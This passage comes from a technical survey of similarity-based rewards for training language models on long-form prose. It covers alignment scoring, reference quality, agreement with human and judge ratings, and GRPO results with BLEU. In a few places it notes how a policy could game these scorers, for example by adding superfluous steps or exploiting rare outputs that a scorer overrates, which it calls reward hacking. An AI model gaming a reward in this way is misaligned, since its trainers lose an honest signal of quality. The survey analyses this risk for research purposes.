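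DTW with embeddings also handles omissions poorly. It has no gap penalty, so when the generated text skips a step, DTW pairs the reference step with a sentence next to where the missing one should be. The only penalty is the distance between the two, which may be small when neighbouring sentences are about the same thing.

### What a change of order costs

The last row of the table is the worst or joint worst in every column. That makes sense if b depends on a, as in a proof or a recipe, but the order is often arbitrary. One of Gulluk and Gevaert's reference chains answers a question about heart size in a chest X-ray in ten steps, including the final answer. The fourth step is that the heart appears somewhat enlarged, and the fifth is that the bones of the thorax are also visible. An output that mentioned the bones first would be just as good.

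If Needleman-Wunsch compares whole steps using the scores above, a perfect copy of this chain gets 10. Swapping the fourth and fifth steps lowers the score to 7. Deleting the fourth step, which answers the question, or replacing it with a false statement lowers the score only to 8. DTW ranks the outputs the same way, giving the swap a distance of 2 and the deletion and the false statement a distance of 1 each.

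Embeddings widen the difference. Suppose the pair score is cosine similarity, and the false version of the fourth step has a similarity of 0.9 to the true one, as would be typical in the tests with negated sentences described above. Suppose the steps about the heart and the bones have a similarity of 0.4. The false statement then lowers the score by 0.1, and the harmless swap lowers it by 1.2, twelve times as much.

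Alignment also treats defects in the reference as content to match. Gulluk and Gevaert had language models write the reference chains, and one chain about a CT scan repeats a sentence about lesions at the edges of the aorta, with two other sentences in between. Under Needleman-Wunsch, an output that reports the lesions only once loses a match and incurs a gap penalty.

### Choosing the elements

The choice of elements to compare can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. For matrix multiplication, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, compare single matrix entries, the smallest units that have a meaning of their own, and count an entry as correct only if it matches exactly. They reject comparing characters because it gives partial credit for a wrong number, such as −130 when the entry should be 135. They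 also reject comparing whole matrices because a single wrong entry then cancels the credit for all the correct ones.

Prose has no such obvious unit. Words are easy to separate, but two sentences can say the same thing in almost entirely different words. Alyami and Finlayson (2026), in *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, show this with two translations of one sentence. An 1885 edition has "On foot to the bazar and buy me certain especial stuffs", and a modern one has "To go to market to buy some material". They gave 1 point for identical words and 0.8 for synonyms found in WordNet, a dictionary database. The alignment they print has only two identical pairs ("to" and "buy") and one pair of synonyms ("stuff" and "material"). "Bazar" and "market" count as a mismatch. Before any gap penalties, the total is 2.8 out of a possible 8, the number of words in the shorter sentence.

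Alignment nevertheless worked very well for their purpose. They needed to find where each page of the old translation ended in the modern edition, so they compared the last 100 words of the page with 100-word windows from the next few modern pages. Using windows also reduced the computation, since both texts are over a million words long. They checked 50 pages by hand and found an accuracy of 0.99, against 0.93 for a method that compared BERT embeddings of the windows. The difference is about three pages out of 50, which is weak evidence that alignment is better in general.

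The task was also much easier than grading. The right passage only had to outscore passages on other subjects, and a few shared words in the right order were enough for that. A reward has to separate good answers from slightly worse ones on the same subject.

The usual alternative to aligning words is to align sentences or reasoning steps. Sentences rarely recur exactly, so the scorer needs a graded measure of their similarity, typically from embeddings. The alignment accounts for order and for missing or extra steps, but the encoder still handles negation and numbers poorly.

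### Alignment or strict positions

The simplest way to compare two sequences in order is to compare their elements position by position. If the output omits an element, every later element moves up one place and is compared with the wrong partner, which Amit and colleagues call an index shift.

Their benchmark, SALT, consists of long tasks with exactly one right answer. In one, a model has to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, so that A becomes T and C becomes G, and vice versa. Suppose the correct answer has 100 letters in random order, and the model's answer is perfect except that the tenth letter is missing. The first nine letters are in the right place, but the other 90 are off by one, and about a quarter of those will match by chance. Comparing by position therefore gives the answer a precision of about 32 percent. Needleman-Wunsch inserts one gap where the letter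 is missing, so all 99 letters match.

Amit and colleagues tried both methods on their tasks. Needleman-Wunsch, with 1 for a match and 0 for everything else, consistently gave higher precision than strict positions, especially on a logic task in which the model lists the truth values of variables. Index shifts therefore do happen in practice and lower the strict scores. The paper's main results still use strict positions. They argue that keeping the output in order is part of the model's task, because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix, or a conclusion at the wrong point in an argument, is often as harmful as a factual error.

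Amit and colleagues also object that alignment maximizes overlap and can hide structural failures. In their example, the reference is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the output is 1, 3. By position, one of the output's two elements is correct, so precision is 50 percent and recall is 20 percent. Alignment matches both elements and raises recall to 40 percent. They say it also lowers precision to 40 percent, but they define precision as matched elements divided by generated elements, which gives two out of two, or 100 percent. The corrected figure arguably supports their objection better, since an output missing three of the reference's five elements now has perfect precision. The low recall still reveals the problem, though, and so would a gap penalty, which they set to zero.

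Scoring by strict position can distort other measurements too. Amit and colleagues report that when 15 percent of the preceding elements are wrong, the next one is right only about half the time. A single omission could produce some of that pattern, because it shifts the later elements out of position and most of them then count as errors. But omissions can't explain all of it, because earlier errors also made the next letter less likely to be right in a controlled experiment on the DNA task, where the researchers edited the earlier part of the model's answer without changing its length.

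Scoring by strict position seems defensible for a matrix, where a number's position is part of its meaning. It would be useless for an essay or a report, where one extra opening sentence would ruin the score of everything after it. Amit and colleagues accept that alignment may be preferable when the facts matter more than their order. For long-form text, alignment is a compromise, because it limits the penalty for each misplaced element but still penalizes changes of order that no reader would mind.

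### Reaction mechanisms

*oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses alignment to test whether language models understand reaction mechanisms in organic chemistry. A mechanism is the sequence of small steps by which the starting materials turn into the product. Many benchmarks check only the final product, which a model may predict correctly without knowing the mechanism. Xu and Zhang collected 196 reactions with 858 steps and had experts check them. For each step, the reference gives its type, the molecule it produces, and a weight for its importance. The weights in each reaction add up to 1.

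The model writes its own list of steps, and a version of Needleman-Wunsch aligns it with the reference. Two steps match if they have the same type. A pair with different types gets no credit and a mild penalty, and a skipped step on either side gets a fixed penalty. Under the strict score, a matched step earns its full weight if the molecule is exactly right and nothing otherwise. The partial score multiplies the weight by the chemical similarity of the two molecules if that similarity is above a threshold.

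Suppose a mechanism has three steps with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model gets the first step right, omits the second, and gets the type of the third right but gives a molecule with a similarity of 0.8 to the reference molecule. The strict score is 0.5, and the partial score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66. A comparison by position would pair the model's last step with the reference's second step, and the two usually wouldn't match.

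The best model in their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got a partial score of 51.3 out of 100, with 77.1 on easy reactions and 36.9 on hard ones. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at naming the types of steps (66.6 against 63.5) but worse under the strict score (42.6 against 47.6), so it more often named the right type of step but got the molecule wrong. A check of the final product could not have shown this. The alignment also labels each step as matched, wrongly typed, missing or superfluous, so a researcher can see where a mechanism goes wrong.

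Alignment suits this task because mechanisms have a definite order, a fixed list of step types and an established way to compare molecules, all of which essays lack. Xu and Zhang found that the ranking of the models barely changed when they replaced their measure of molecular similarity with another.

The final score adds up the credit for the reference steps, while the penalties only influence which steps the algorithm pairs. Superfluous steps therefore don't directly reduce the score. This flaw matters more for training than for testing, because training on the score gives a policy an incentive to add such steps.

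### Toxicity pathways and agreement with a judge

*ToxReason* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations written in ordinary sentences, which brings it closer to long-form text. A model has to explain how a chemical harms the liver, heart or kidneys, and the reference is a causal pathway from a toxicology database. In one five-event pathway, a drug activates the glucocorticoid receptor, certain enzymes become less active, the liver burns less fat, triglycerides accumulate, and the liver becomes fatty.

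The scorer turns each step into an embedding and runs Needleman-Wunsch with cosine similarity as the score for a pair and −0.3 for a gap. Additional thresholds and a small penalty deal with pairs of low similarity. The scorer then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

score = (total − min) / (max − min)

Here max is the number of steps in the shorter sequence, and min is −0.3 times the combined number of steps in both. For the fatty-liver pathway, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote three steps: activation of the receptor disturbs gene expression, fat and oxidative stress build up, and chronic injury follows. If these paired with three reference events at similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 (invented figures), the total would be 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. With a max of 3 and a min of −2.4, the score would be 3.6 / 5.4 = 0.67.

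Because max depends on the shorter sequence, the formula inflates the scores of very short answers. An answer consisting of a single step copied from the reference would have a total of 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, a max of 1 and a min of −1.8, giving a score of 1.6 / 2.8 = 0.57. In Park and colleagues' comparison of 16 models, only one averages above 0.52, and they had trained it on the alignment score. Dividing by the length of the reference instead would avoid the problem. In GRPO, that division would have no effect because every output in a group has the same reference, whereas a divisor that depends on the output's own length can change the ranking within the group.

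Park and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the explanations on a scale up to 10 and compared its ratings with the alignment scores. For the judge's overall rating, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.703. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.837. Both correlations were lower for biological accuracy, at 0.457 and 0.692 respectively. Park and colleagues take the overall result as evidence that the judge is reliable. Someone looking for a reward signal might be tempted to take it instead as evidence that the alignment score measures quality.

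The correlations are not strong evidence that the scorer would work as a reward for GRPO. The published averages for the 16 models give nearly the same Pearson figure, 0.70, so the correlations appear to compare whole models. GRPO requires a scorer to rank several answers from one model to the same question, and a scorer can be poor at this even if it puts models in the right order on average.

The model trained on the alignment score has an alignment score of 0.720, far above the next best at 0.519, but the judge rated it only slightly higher than GPT-5.1, at 5.642 against 5.523. Without this model, the Pearson correlation between alignment score and judge rating rises to about 0.82 for the remaining 15. Extrapolating from those 15 models would give the trained model a much higher rating than it received from the judge.

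The judge wasn't independent either, because its instructions included the reference pathway. It marked down the untrained model's explanation of the fatty liver partly for mentioning oxidative stress, inflammation and cell death, which the pathway doesn't contain. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such pathways are canonical and may not cover all real toxic mechanisms. If an explanation described a real mechanism missing from the database, the alignment score and the judge's score would probably both be lower, and their agreement would count as evidence that both were accurate.

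## Whether closeness to a reference measures quality

The scorers described so far measure similarity in very different ways, but using any of them as a reward relies on the same argument, which has four premises.

1. The reference is a good answer.
2. Outputs nearer to the reference are better than outputs further away from it.
3. The scorer measures the kind of nearness that matters.
4. The resulting order still holds for the outputs that the policy will come to produce during training.

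If all four are true, a policy that raises its score also writes better. They don't have to be true in every case. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, and a scorer that ranks those answers correctly somewhat more often than not can still be useful. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts, but mistakes that always go in the same direction add up.

Most of the evidence on the first three premises comes from translation and summarisation, where researchers have long compared scorers with human judgments.

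### References that are worse than the outputs

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rate summaries by several language models and the reference summaries from two standard datasets. The references in one dataset, XSUM, come from the bold text at the top of BBC articles. These references averaged 0.37 for faithfulness to the article, on a scale from 0 to 1, while summaries by Instruct Davinci, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, averaged 0.97.

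Similarity to an unfaithful reference is a poor measure of faithfulness. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues compared how ROUGE-L and human raters ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked the opposite way. For faithfulness on XSUM, tau was −0.27, so, ignoring ties, ROUGE-L scored the less faithful of two systems higher about 63 percent of the time. BERTScore did little better, at −0.23, as one would expect, since it is more sophisticated but still measures similarity to the same bad references. On the other dataset, CNN/DailyMail, where annotators found the references much more relevant than XSUM's, ROUGE-L's tau with relevance was 0.72.

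A model that imitates a reference can also pick up its faults. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when the prompt included five XSUM references as examples.

XSUM is an extreme case because nobody wrote its references as summaries of the whole article. But references written for the purpose can also score below model outputs. *REBEAL* (2026) looked at the 2024 campaigns of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Annotators in these campaigns marked the errors in each translation, and the human reference ranked below the best system in every campaign. In *References Matter* (2025), three students of computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing who or what had written them. Claude-3.5 equalled or beat the human-written references on all four criteria, though by no more than 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

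How much this matters depends on how well the policy writes compared with the reference. A small model that writes worse than the reference can still learn from it. Once some of the policy's answers are better than the reference, the scorer can't measure the improvement and may well give higher scores to answers that resemble the weaker reference. Something similar has happened in evaluation. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) points out that people substantially preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier fine-tuned models, while ROUGE scored GPT-3's significantly lower.

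The obvious remedy is to have a stronger model write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this and cites a study in which people preferred summaries by language models to those by freelance writers up to 84 percent of the time. It also cites earlier findings that high-quality references significantly improve the agreement between scorers and people. This works for small models, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to write the references.

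Another option is to generate many candidates and use the best one as the reference, but that requires a reliable way to identify it. *In the Blind* (2026) tried this for translation, using seven models to write candidates and three reference-free scorers to choose among them. Two of the scorers failed when comparing the top candidates, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a reference. The paper's main finding is a failure that none of the three scorers detected.

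### One reference and many good answers

Even an excellent reference is only one of many possible answers. *References Matter* scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same document. The average ROUGE-L across three datasets was between 25 and 29 out of 100, even though researchers treat all of these summaries as gold standards.

The low average is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but the spread is more worrying. In a dataset of news articles, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores (based on single-word overlap) among human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on average. The range across all the tested systems was less than 20 points, though the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the sets of references differ slightly. If a policy had written those human summaries, GRPO would have strongly reinforced some and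 suppressed others, largely because of how closely their wording happened to match the references.

A different reference could reverse these judgments. *References Matter* repeatedly drew one reference per document at random and ranked the summarisation systems by their scores. For BLEU and ROUGE, the rankings from different draws correlated only weakly to moderately on two of the three datasets, and some pairs correlated negatively. BERTScore's rankings were more stable on the news articles but not on a dataset covering 12 genres.

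Closeness to a reference is an even less reliable measure of quality for open questions. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) studied ELI5, a dataset of questions such as "What causes traffic?", which people can answer in many ways, often with analogies. ROUGE-L couldn't distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. Trivial baselines scored only slightly lower than strong upper bounds, which were also low.

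However, these errors may average out. If a reference compares traffic to water in a pipe, answers that use the same analogy score higher, but the reference for the next question will reward something else. Over thousands of prompts, training reinforces whatever the references have in common. With good references, this includes accuracy and relevance, but also any habits their writers share.

Translation offers an example of such a habit. Translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, which makes their text less natural than ordinary prose in the target language. Researchers call this translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that translationese in the references gives an unfair advantage to systems that also produce it. They commissioned a second German reference for a set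 of English news texts, then asked linguists to paraphrase both references as much as possible. They had people rate the four references for accuracy and used each to rank 22 translation systems with BLEU.

| Reference | Human rating of the reference (0–100) | Kendall's tau between BLEU and human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
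| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |

A good answer isn't automatically a good reference, since the paraphrases got lower ratings but produced better rankings when used as references. The ratings may be slightly unfair to the paraphrases, because a translation that follows the original's word order is easier to check.

In a follow-up paper, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag, Foster and colleagues developed one system to do well on standard references and another to do well on paraphrased ones. The first beat the second by 5.2 BLEU points on new texts with standard references, but professional linguists rated it lower on average, 4.27 against 4.72 on a scale up to 6. They found the second system's translation more fluent in 63.8 percent of cases and the first system's in 27.2 percent. Neither system used reinforcement learning.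 The researchers used BLEU only to decide which training steps to include and how to rerank candidate translations, yet even this moderate pressure towards standard references led to a worse system.

### Whether more references help

With several references, an output only has to resemble one of them to score well. This makes the scores more reliable in some studies but not in others.

In *References Matter*, adding references improved the correlation with human ratings for summaries from 2017 to 2019, but made no difference or slightly reduced it for summaries by modern language models. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) found that using four references instead of one hardly changed ROUGE's correlations with human judgments for whole systems, but raised its correlation for individual summaries by 18 percent. The gain is encouraging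 because individual outputs matter more for a reward. In translation, *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) found that averaging the scores from several references, or taking the highest, improved the scoring of individual segments, though it advises against using low-quality references at all.

*SQuALITY* (2022), a dataset of long stories with several summaries each, is closer to long-form text, and the number of references made no substantial difference there. An output's highest score against any of the references was close to its average score, so it didn't much matter which reference the scorer used. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell also saw no gain from giving BLEU several references at once. Two standard translations share translationese, so the second doesn't correct the first one's bias. Adding paraphrases also had little effect, because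 most of the words that matched a paraphrase already matched a standard translation.

More references seem to help when they cover good answers that the first one missed. Covering those answers is much easier when they are short and factual than when they are essays.

### One wrong word in a long text

Even if the reference is good and texts closer to it in content are better, the scorer still has to measure that closeness accurately. As the earlier examples showed, one missing "not" or one wrong number barely lowers the score of a long text, although a reader may reject the whole text because of it.

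An answer with one serious error often differs from the reference in other ways too. In the population example from Chang and colleagues, the better answer also matched the reference's language labels, so BLEU could score it higher without giving the population figure any special weight. This defence is weaker when a fluent policy's answers are all well organised and differ mainly in whether one detail is correct.

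A more direct solution is to check for specific points instead of comparing whole texts. Jiang and colleagues use a language model to extract checkable content and style points from each reference, and a simple program then looks for them in the output. If a drug dose were one of ten content points, an answer with the wrong dose would lose a tenth of its content score, instead of the error counting as one word among hundreds. This still depends on the language model choosing the right points, and the program won't detect a false claim elsewhere in the answer.

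*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) offers some support for checking specific points. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, human ratings agreed more closely with exact match, which looks for known short answers, than with GPT-4o's judgments. ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed poorly with human ratings on ASQA and on a second dataset, Antique, but well on a third, WikiEval. A scorer's reliability can evidently vary greatly with the kind of question, so anyone planning to use one as a reward should test it on their own kind of prompt.

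*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tested BERTScore as a training signal for reconstructing a text from a language model's internal activations, a task where only content matters. The researchers trained the model on pairs of better and worse outputs, chosen by either BERTScore or a language-model judge. With BERTScore, the reconstructions got slightly worse at preserving both the gist and the details of the source. With a judge that scored only gist or only details, they improved substantially on both, even though their BERTScores fell. The judge had an advantage, since the final test measured much the same things as its rewards. BERTScore barely rose when it was the target, so it seems to have been too weak a signal to teach the model much.

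### How often BLEU agrees with chatbot users

The most favourable evidence for similarity rewards comes from Chang and colleagues, who tested the first three premises together. They sampled 900 pairs of answers from a public dataset collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers to the same prompt. They had other language models write references, but some of these models refused to answer certain prompts, which left 889 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score, which would happen half the time if the score were no better than guessing.

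| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

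The last figure, for the larger reward model, is uncertain because the paper gives 77.6 percent in its analysis but 75.6 percent in its introduction, where it concludes that BLEU is almost as good. The lower figure would put the larger reward model behind the smaller one. BLEU trails the larger model by about 30 of the 889 pairs under the analysis figure and about 12 under the introduction figure. Sampling error alone is about 1.5 percentage points for each figure, so BLEU comes close to the reward models either way.

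The length baseline, which ignores the content of the answers, already gets 65.1 percent. BLEU with five references scores 9.1 points higher, and the larger reward model scores 12.5 points higher. BLEU does measure more than length, though. Chang and colleagues also tested its n-gram precision and brevity penalty separately, and neither reached high agreement on its own.

The quality of the reference matters a great deal. With references from the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, BLEU did worse than the length rule. Gemini-2.5-Pro is much stronger, but its references were far longer than the answers, which probably explains its middling result. Across the reference models, the gap in length between references and answers correlated with agreement at −0.78. This correlation is based on only nine models, but it is consistent with BLEU's brevity penalty, which lowers the scores of answers shorter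 than the reference. Trimming references to a typical answer length might therefore be an easy way to improve agreement.

The effect of the number of references is harder to judge because Chang and colleagues also changed which models wrote them. The two-reference set came from Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet was added only in the set of four. A single Claude reference already gives more than 72 percent, so going from the best single reference to five adds about two points at most.

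With a single Claude reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, both put on the same scale, did better than either alone, so their errors seem to be partly different.

Chang and colleagues then used Claude's references on a larger set of 18,219 examples to compare kinds of task. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and coding and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results to equivalent expressions that look different, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The good result for writing is perhaps surprising, since a writing prompt has many acceptable answers. One possible explanation is that many of the weaker answers failed in obvious ways, such as by ignoring the requested format, and comparison with a reference can reveal such failures even if the reference's content is quite different.

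The test was easier in several ways than scoring answers during training. Chang and colleagues removed all pairs that users had rated as ties, which are the hardest to rank. The two answers usually came from different chatbots, whereas GRPO compares several answers from one policy. Chang and colleagues also excluded answers of more than 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so the results provide little evidence about longer reports and essays.

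Agreement with users is also not the same as quality. Users don't always check facts, and if they prefer a confident wrong answer, a scorer gets credit for preferring it too. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), which collected 3,478 human comparisons of long answers, even expert annotators frequently disagreed with one another. Perfect agreement is therefore impossible, and 74.2 percent may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

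### Metrics and reward models

A metric from 2002 can perform nearly as well as reward models, which is less surprising if the two are the same kind of thing. Gehrmann argues that they are, and that two research communities study them under different names. Metrics and reward models both score the quality of a generated text, and their developers want the scores to match human judgment. The two also share problems, such as a preference for long answers.

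To show how separate the two fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and examined their citations. Fewer than 10 percent of the citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers went to work on the same topic. Gehrmann assigned cited papers to fields by searching their titles and abstracts for words such as "metric", "reward" and "policy". This method is crude, but the pattern was stable over the years.

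Two small experiments test whether the communities can learn from each other. In the first, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the harder part of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the better of two translations. CometKiwi was right 86 percent of the time for translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o, the better of the two large language models tested. For English into German, it was one point behind the best model. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59 percent from both languages, while the best models reached 71 percent from German and 77 percent from Chinese.

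The second experiment used human judgments of whether a summary's claims come from the article it summarises. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the judgments, and the best of several prompted language models reached 0.50. The metric had a considerable advantage because its training data was of the same kind as the test data. The language models were general-purpose judges, so the result doesn't show how a trained reward model would have done.

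These results support the idea that reward-model researchers should try existing metrics before building new ones. They are weak evidence for similarity scorers, because neither metric compares an output with a reference. CometKiwi compares a translation with the original text, and the other metric compares a summary with its article. Both learned from human ratings, as reward models do. BLEU serves the same role as a reward model but computes its score very differently, and only that difference makes the four premises necessary.

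Gehrmann also describes how metrics and reward models differ in use. A metric usually measures one aspect of quality in one kind of text, whereas a reward model has to handle every kind of prompt that appears in training, and its scores may have to reflect a company's rules on when to refuse a request. Gehrmann therefore recommends that the two fields share methods without merging, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A scorer's results can match human judgments on typical outputs and still be wrong on rare ones.

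### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the fourth premise

Rare outputs hardly affect an agreement study. Suppose that one output in a thousand has some feature that BLEU greatly overrates. The 889 pairs in the Chatbot Arena test contain 1,778 outputs, so about two would have the feature, and they could change the agreement rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. A training run that samples eight outputs for each of 5,000 prompts, as Chang and colleagues' main runs did, would produce about 40 such outputs even if the policy never changed. Any of them could set off the reward hacking described earlier.

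A larger test set would contain more of these outputs but wouldn't solve the problem, because the fourth premise is about a distribution of outputs that doesn't exist until training begins and that depends on the scorer being tested.

A scorer's ranking of outputs could also become less reliable without any exploitation, because the policy improves. In *References Matter*, the correlations between scorers and human ratings of individual summaries were weak at best for older systems and generally even lower for modern language models. Earlier research had also found that correlations fell as outputs got better. The comparison in *References Matter* is confounded by genre, since the older summaries were all of news articles and the newer ones covered 12 genres. But the decline is plausible, because good answers differ in subtler ways than bad ones, and a scorer that detects gross failures is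 less able to tell answers apart once those failures are gone.

Chang and colleagues roughly checked how well BLEU's agreement with users predicts the results of training. They trained the same model on references from five different language models, then compared its final performance with how well BLEU had agreed with users when given references from the same source. The correlation was 0.34, which they call moderately strong. Differences in agreement would then account for about 12 percent of the variation in performance, but with only five models the true correlation could easily be zero or much higher.

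## What training on similarity rewards has done for prose

Only training runs can show whether a scorer keeps ranking outputs correctly once a policy has adapted to it. Chang and colleagues cite early attempts to train translation and other systems on BLEU and similar scores, in which training was unstable and output got worse. They tried again with stronger starting models and GRPO. Other groups have trained language models on ROUGE-L, BERTScore and embedding similarity.

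### BLEU compared with a reward model

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the public collection mentioned earlier. Before training, they had the model answer every prompt, scored the answers with BLEU, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. The references came with the collection, and people had written 45 percent of those in the pool, while language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. They trained the model for one pass through the 5,000 prompts, generating eight outputs of at most 512 tokens for each prompt.

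Chang and colleagues started with base models, which have learned to predict text but which their developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B handled chat prompts so poorly that they first trained it with SFT on all 50,000 examples. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same 5,000 prompts with SFT and with GRPO using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the two Qwen models with random numbers as rewards as well, because random rewards had improved some Qwen models' mathematics in earlier research.

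GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks of questions and user requests. The table gives the averages, out of 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, the first round of SFT) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
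| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. Random rewards did not have the same effect, so the gain isn't just a by-product of running GRPO. Compared with training on a reward model, BLEU scored 1.3 points lower on the 7B model, 2.4 points lower on the smaller Qwen model, and 0.6 points higher on Llama. The 7B gap comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the BLEU-trained 7B model was ahead by about 0.2 points.

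Differences of about a point probably don't mean much here. In a smaller experiment with the 1,000 hardest prompts, the 7B model scored 45.3 when trained with BLEU and 44.1 when trained with the reward model, which is the opposite order. Using five times as many prompts didn't improve the BLEU-trained model's score.

The choice of prompts mattered far more. With 1,000 prompts each, training on the hardest gave 45.3, on random ones 40.7, on medium ones 38.8 and on the easiest 33.4. The last score is slightly below the untrained model's 34.3, although the paper describes every case as an improvement. Training with the reward model was much less sensitive to the choice of prompts. Training the 7B model with it on the 5,000 prompts it had scored lowest gave an average of 45.8, almost the same as with the prompts selected using BLEU.

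A likely explanation is that the hardest prompts are the ones on which the base model fails outright. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise with some Korean mixed in. An output like that shares almost nothing with the reference, so BLEU easily separates it from an answer that attempts the task. When the model already answers sensibly, the differences between outputs are finer, and BLEU measures them poorly. If this is right, much of the improvement is the model learning to do what it is asked. That is useful, but it doesn't mean BLEU can improve a model that already does what it is asked.

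The references mattered as well. Chang and colleagues repeated the 1,000-prompt run with references from several sources.

| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 45.3 |
| Five sources together, including the original | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked highest of these models on Chatbot Arena, but its references were practically useless. They averaged about 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, while the policy could write at most 512. The length problem that lowered BLEU's agreement with users seems to have hurt training much more.

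BERTScore with five references reached 44.2, the same as BLEU with five. The average of BLEU and the reward model had agreed with users better than either scorer alone, but training on it gave 43.9, slightly less than training on either one. The differences are small, but there is no sign that its closer agreement with users improved the trained model.

On the creative tasks in one of the benchmarks, the BLEU-trained 7B model scored about the same as the model trained with the reward model (66.7 versus 67.2), even though a single reference might be expected to do the most harm in creative writing, where good answers differ most. The judge rated each answer separately, so the scores don't measure whether the BLEU-trained model's stories had become more alike.

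### Human readers and fact-checks

All these scores come from a language model acting as judge, so Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Each pair had one answer from the 7B model trained with BLEU and one from the 7B model trained with the reward model. The first annotator rated the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of the pairs, and the second in 52.5 percent.

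These figures count ties as wins for the BLEU model. The second annotator rated its answer better or equal in 63 pairs and worse in 57, so if more than six of the 63 were ties, that annotator preferred the other model more often. This is quite possible, because in nearly half of the pairs at least one annotator chose a tie. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they hadn't set up the task. When both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Given these results, the two models could be about equally good, or either could be modestly better. Nobody compared the BLEU model with the SFT model in this way.

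Chang and colleagues measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. The score combines the share of claims that the results support with a check that the answer contains enough supported claims. The BLEU-trained 7B model beat both the SFT model and the model trained with the reward model on two of three question sets. On the third, it matched the model trained with the reward model.

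This is surprising for a scorer that gives names and numbers no extra weight. But a correct date sometimes matches the reference and a wrong one almost never does, and over thousands of prompts that small difference in reward may outweigh the accidental matches in wording. VeriScore doesn't check whether the answer addresses the question, though.

Jiang and colleagues give a contrary example from their experiments, in which a BLEU-trained 3B model wrongly denied that Facebook's parent company had changed its legal name, while the SFT model answered correctly. They were arguing for a rival method and may have chosen the example for that reason, so it is weak evidence.

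### Starting from a model that already follows instructions

Li and colleagues started from the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used about 29,500 prompts from three datasets, with responses averaging 185 words:

- ELI5, whose references are answers by Reddit users
- Alpaca, whose references come from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model
- LongForm, which takes passages from sources such as Wikipedia and pairs each with an instruction that a language model wrote to fit it

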